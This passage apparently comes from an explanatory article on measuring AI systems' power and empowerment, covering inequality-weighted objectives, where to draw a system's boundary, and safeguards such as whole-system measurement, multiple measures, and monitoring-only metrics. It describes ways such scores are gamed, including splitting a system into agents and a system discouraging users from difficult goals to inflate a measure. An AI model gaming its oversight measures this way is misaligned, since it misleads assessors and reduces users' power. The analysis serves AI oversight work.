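Increasing one agent's empowerment can reduce that of others. In a simulated flock of 100 agents, 99 acted to increase the empowerment of one leader. Those 99 aligned with each other and gave up their freedom of direction, while the leader moved in the opposite direction. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27–56% of computer-generated environments.

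Heitzig and Potham's objective gives more weight to people with little power, so an unequal split lowers the score. With their inequality setting at 1, two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of 2 bits. If one has 6 bits and the other has none, the combined score is about −0.02, although the total is the same. However, the formula covers only people, so an AI system could become far more powerful than any of them without lowering the score, as long as they kept their own power.

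### Making scores harder to game

The most useful precaution is probably to measure whole systems. The developer's three changes to the office system leave the end states of the whole arrangement the same, so an assessor who counts those end states will not be misled. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) describes a way to check whether a group of components is safe together, and to update the analysis whenever a tool is added or removed.

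Deciding where the AI system ends is difficult. An assessor could include every program, account and person whose behaviour the system can reliably direct. This would cover the dispatcher and the payment service that follows the system's instructions, and also Armstrong's helper if the assessor counted anything the agent built to pursue its goal. But a very wide boundary might include most of a company, and the assessor would then learn little about the AI system from the score.

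Another precaution is to use several measures that fail for different reasons. Merging tools lowers the number of tools but not the resources, while moving a budget lowers the resources but not the number of tools. Setting a separate limit for each measure works better than combining them into one weighted score, where a fall in one could hide a rise in another, but it causes more false alarms. Separate limits still fail if the measures share a weakness. For example, dividing the office system into three agents lowers each agent's number of tools, resources and reachable states at once, so adding more measures of each agent might not help.

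Developers could also keep some measures for monitoring and never train on them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend this for their log-based lower bound on goal revelation, warning that rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. In the earlier example, a success rate of 75% gave a bound of 0.79 bits. If the system discouraged users from attempting anything difficult, that rate might rise to 95%. The bound would then more than double, to 1.63 bits, even though users would have less power. The formula also assumes that users pursue every goal on the list equally often, which would no longer be true.

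Keeping a measure out of training doesn't fully protect it, because developers may still use it to choose between versions of a system. Suppose ten versions are equally powerful, and the measure's random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. If a developer releases the version with the lowest score, that score will be about 0.77 bits too low on average, even if nobody trained on the measure or tried to cheat. Measuring the chosen version again with fresh tests would remove this bias, unless the developer kept choosing new versions until one passed.
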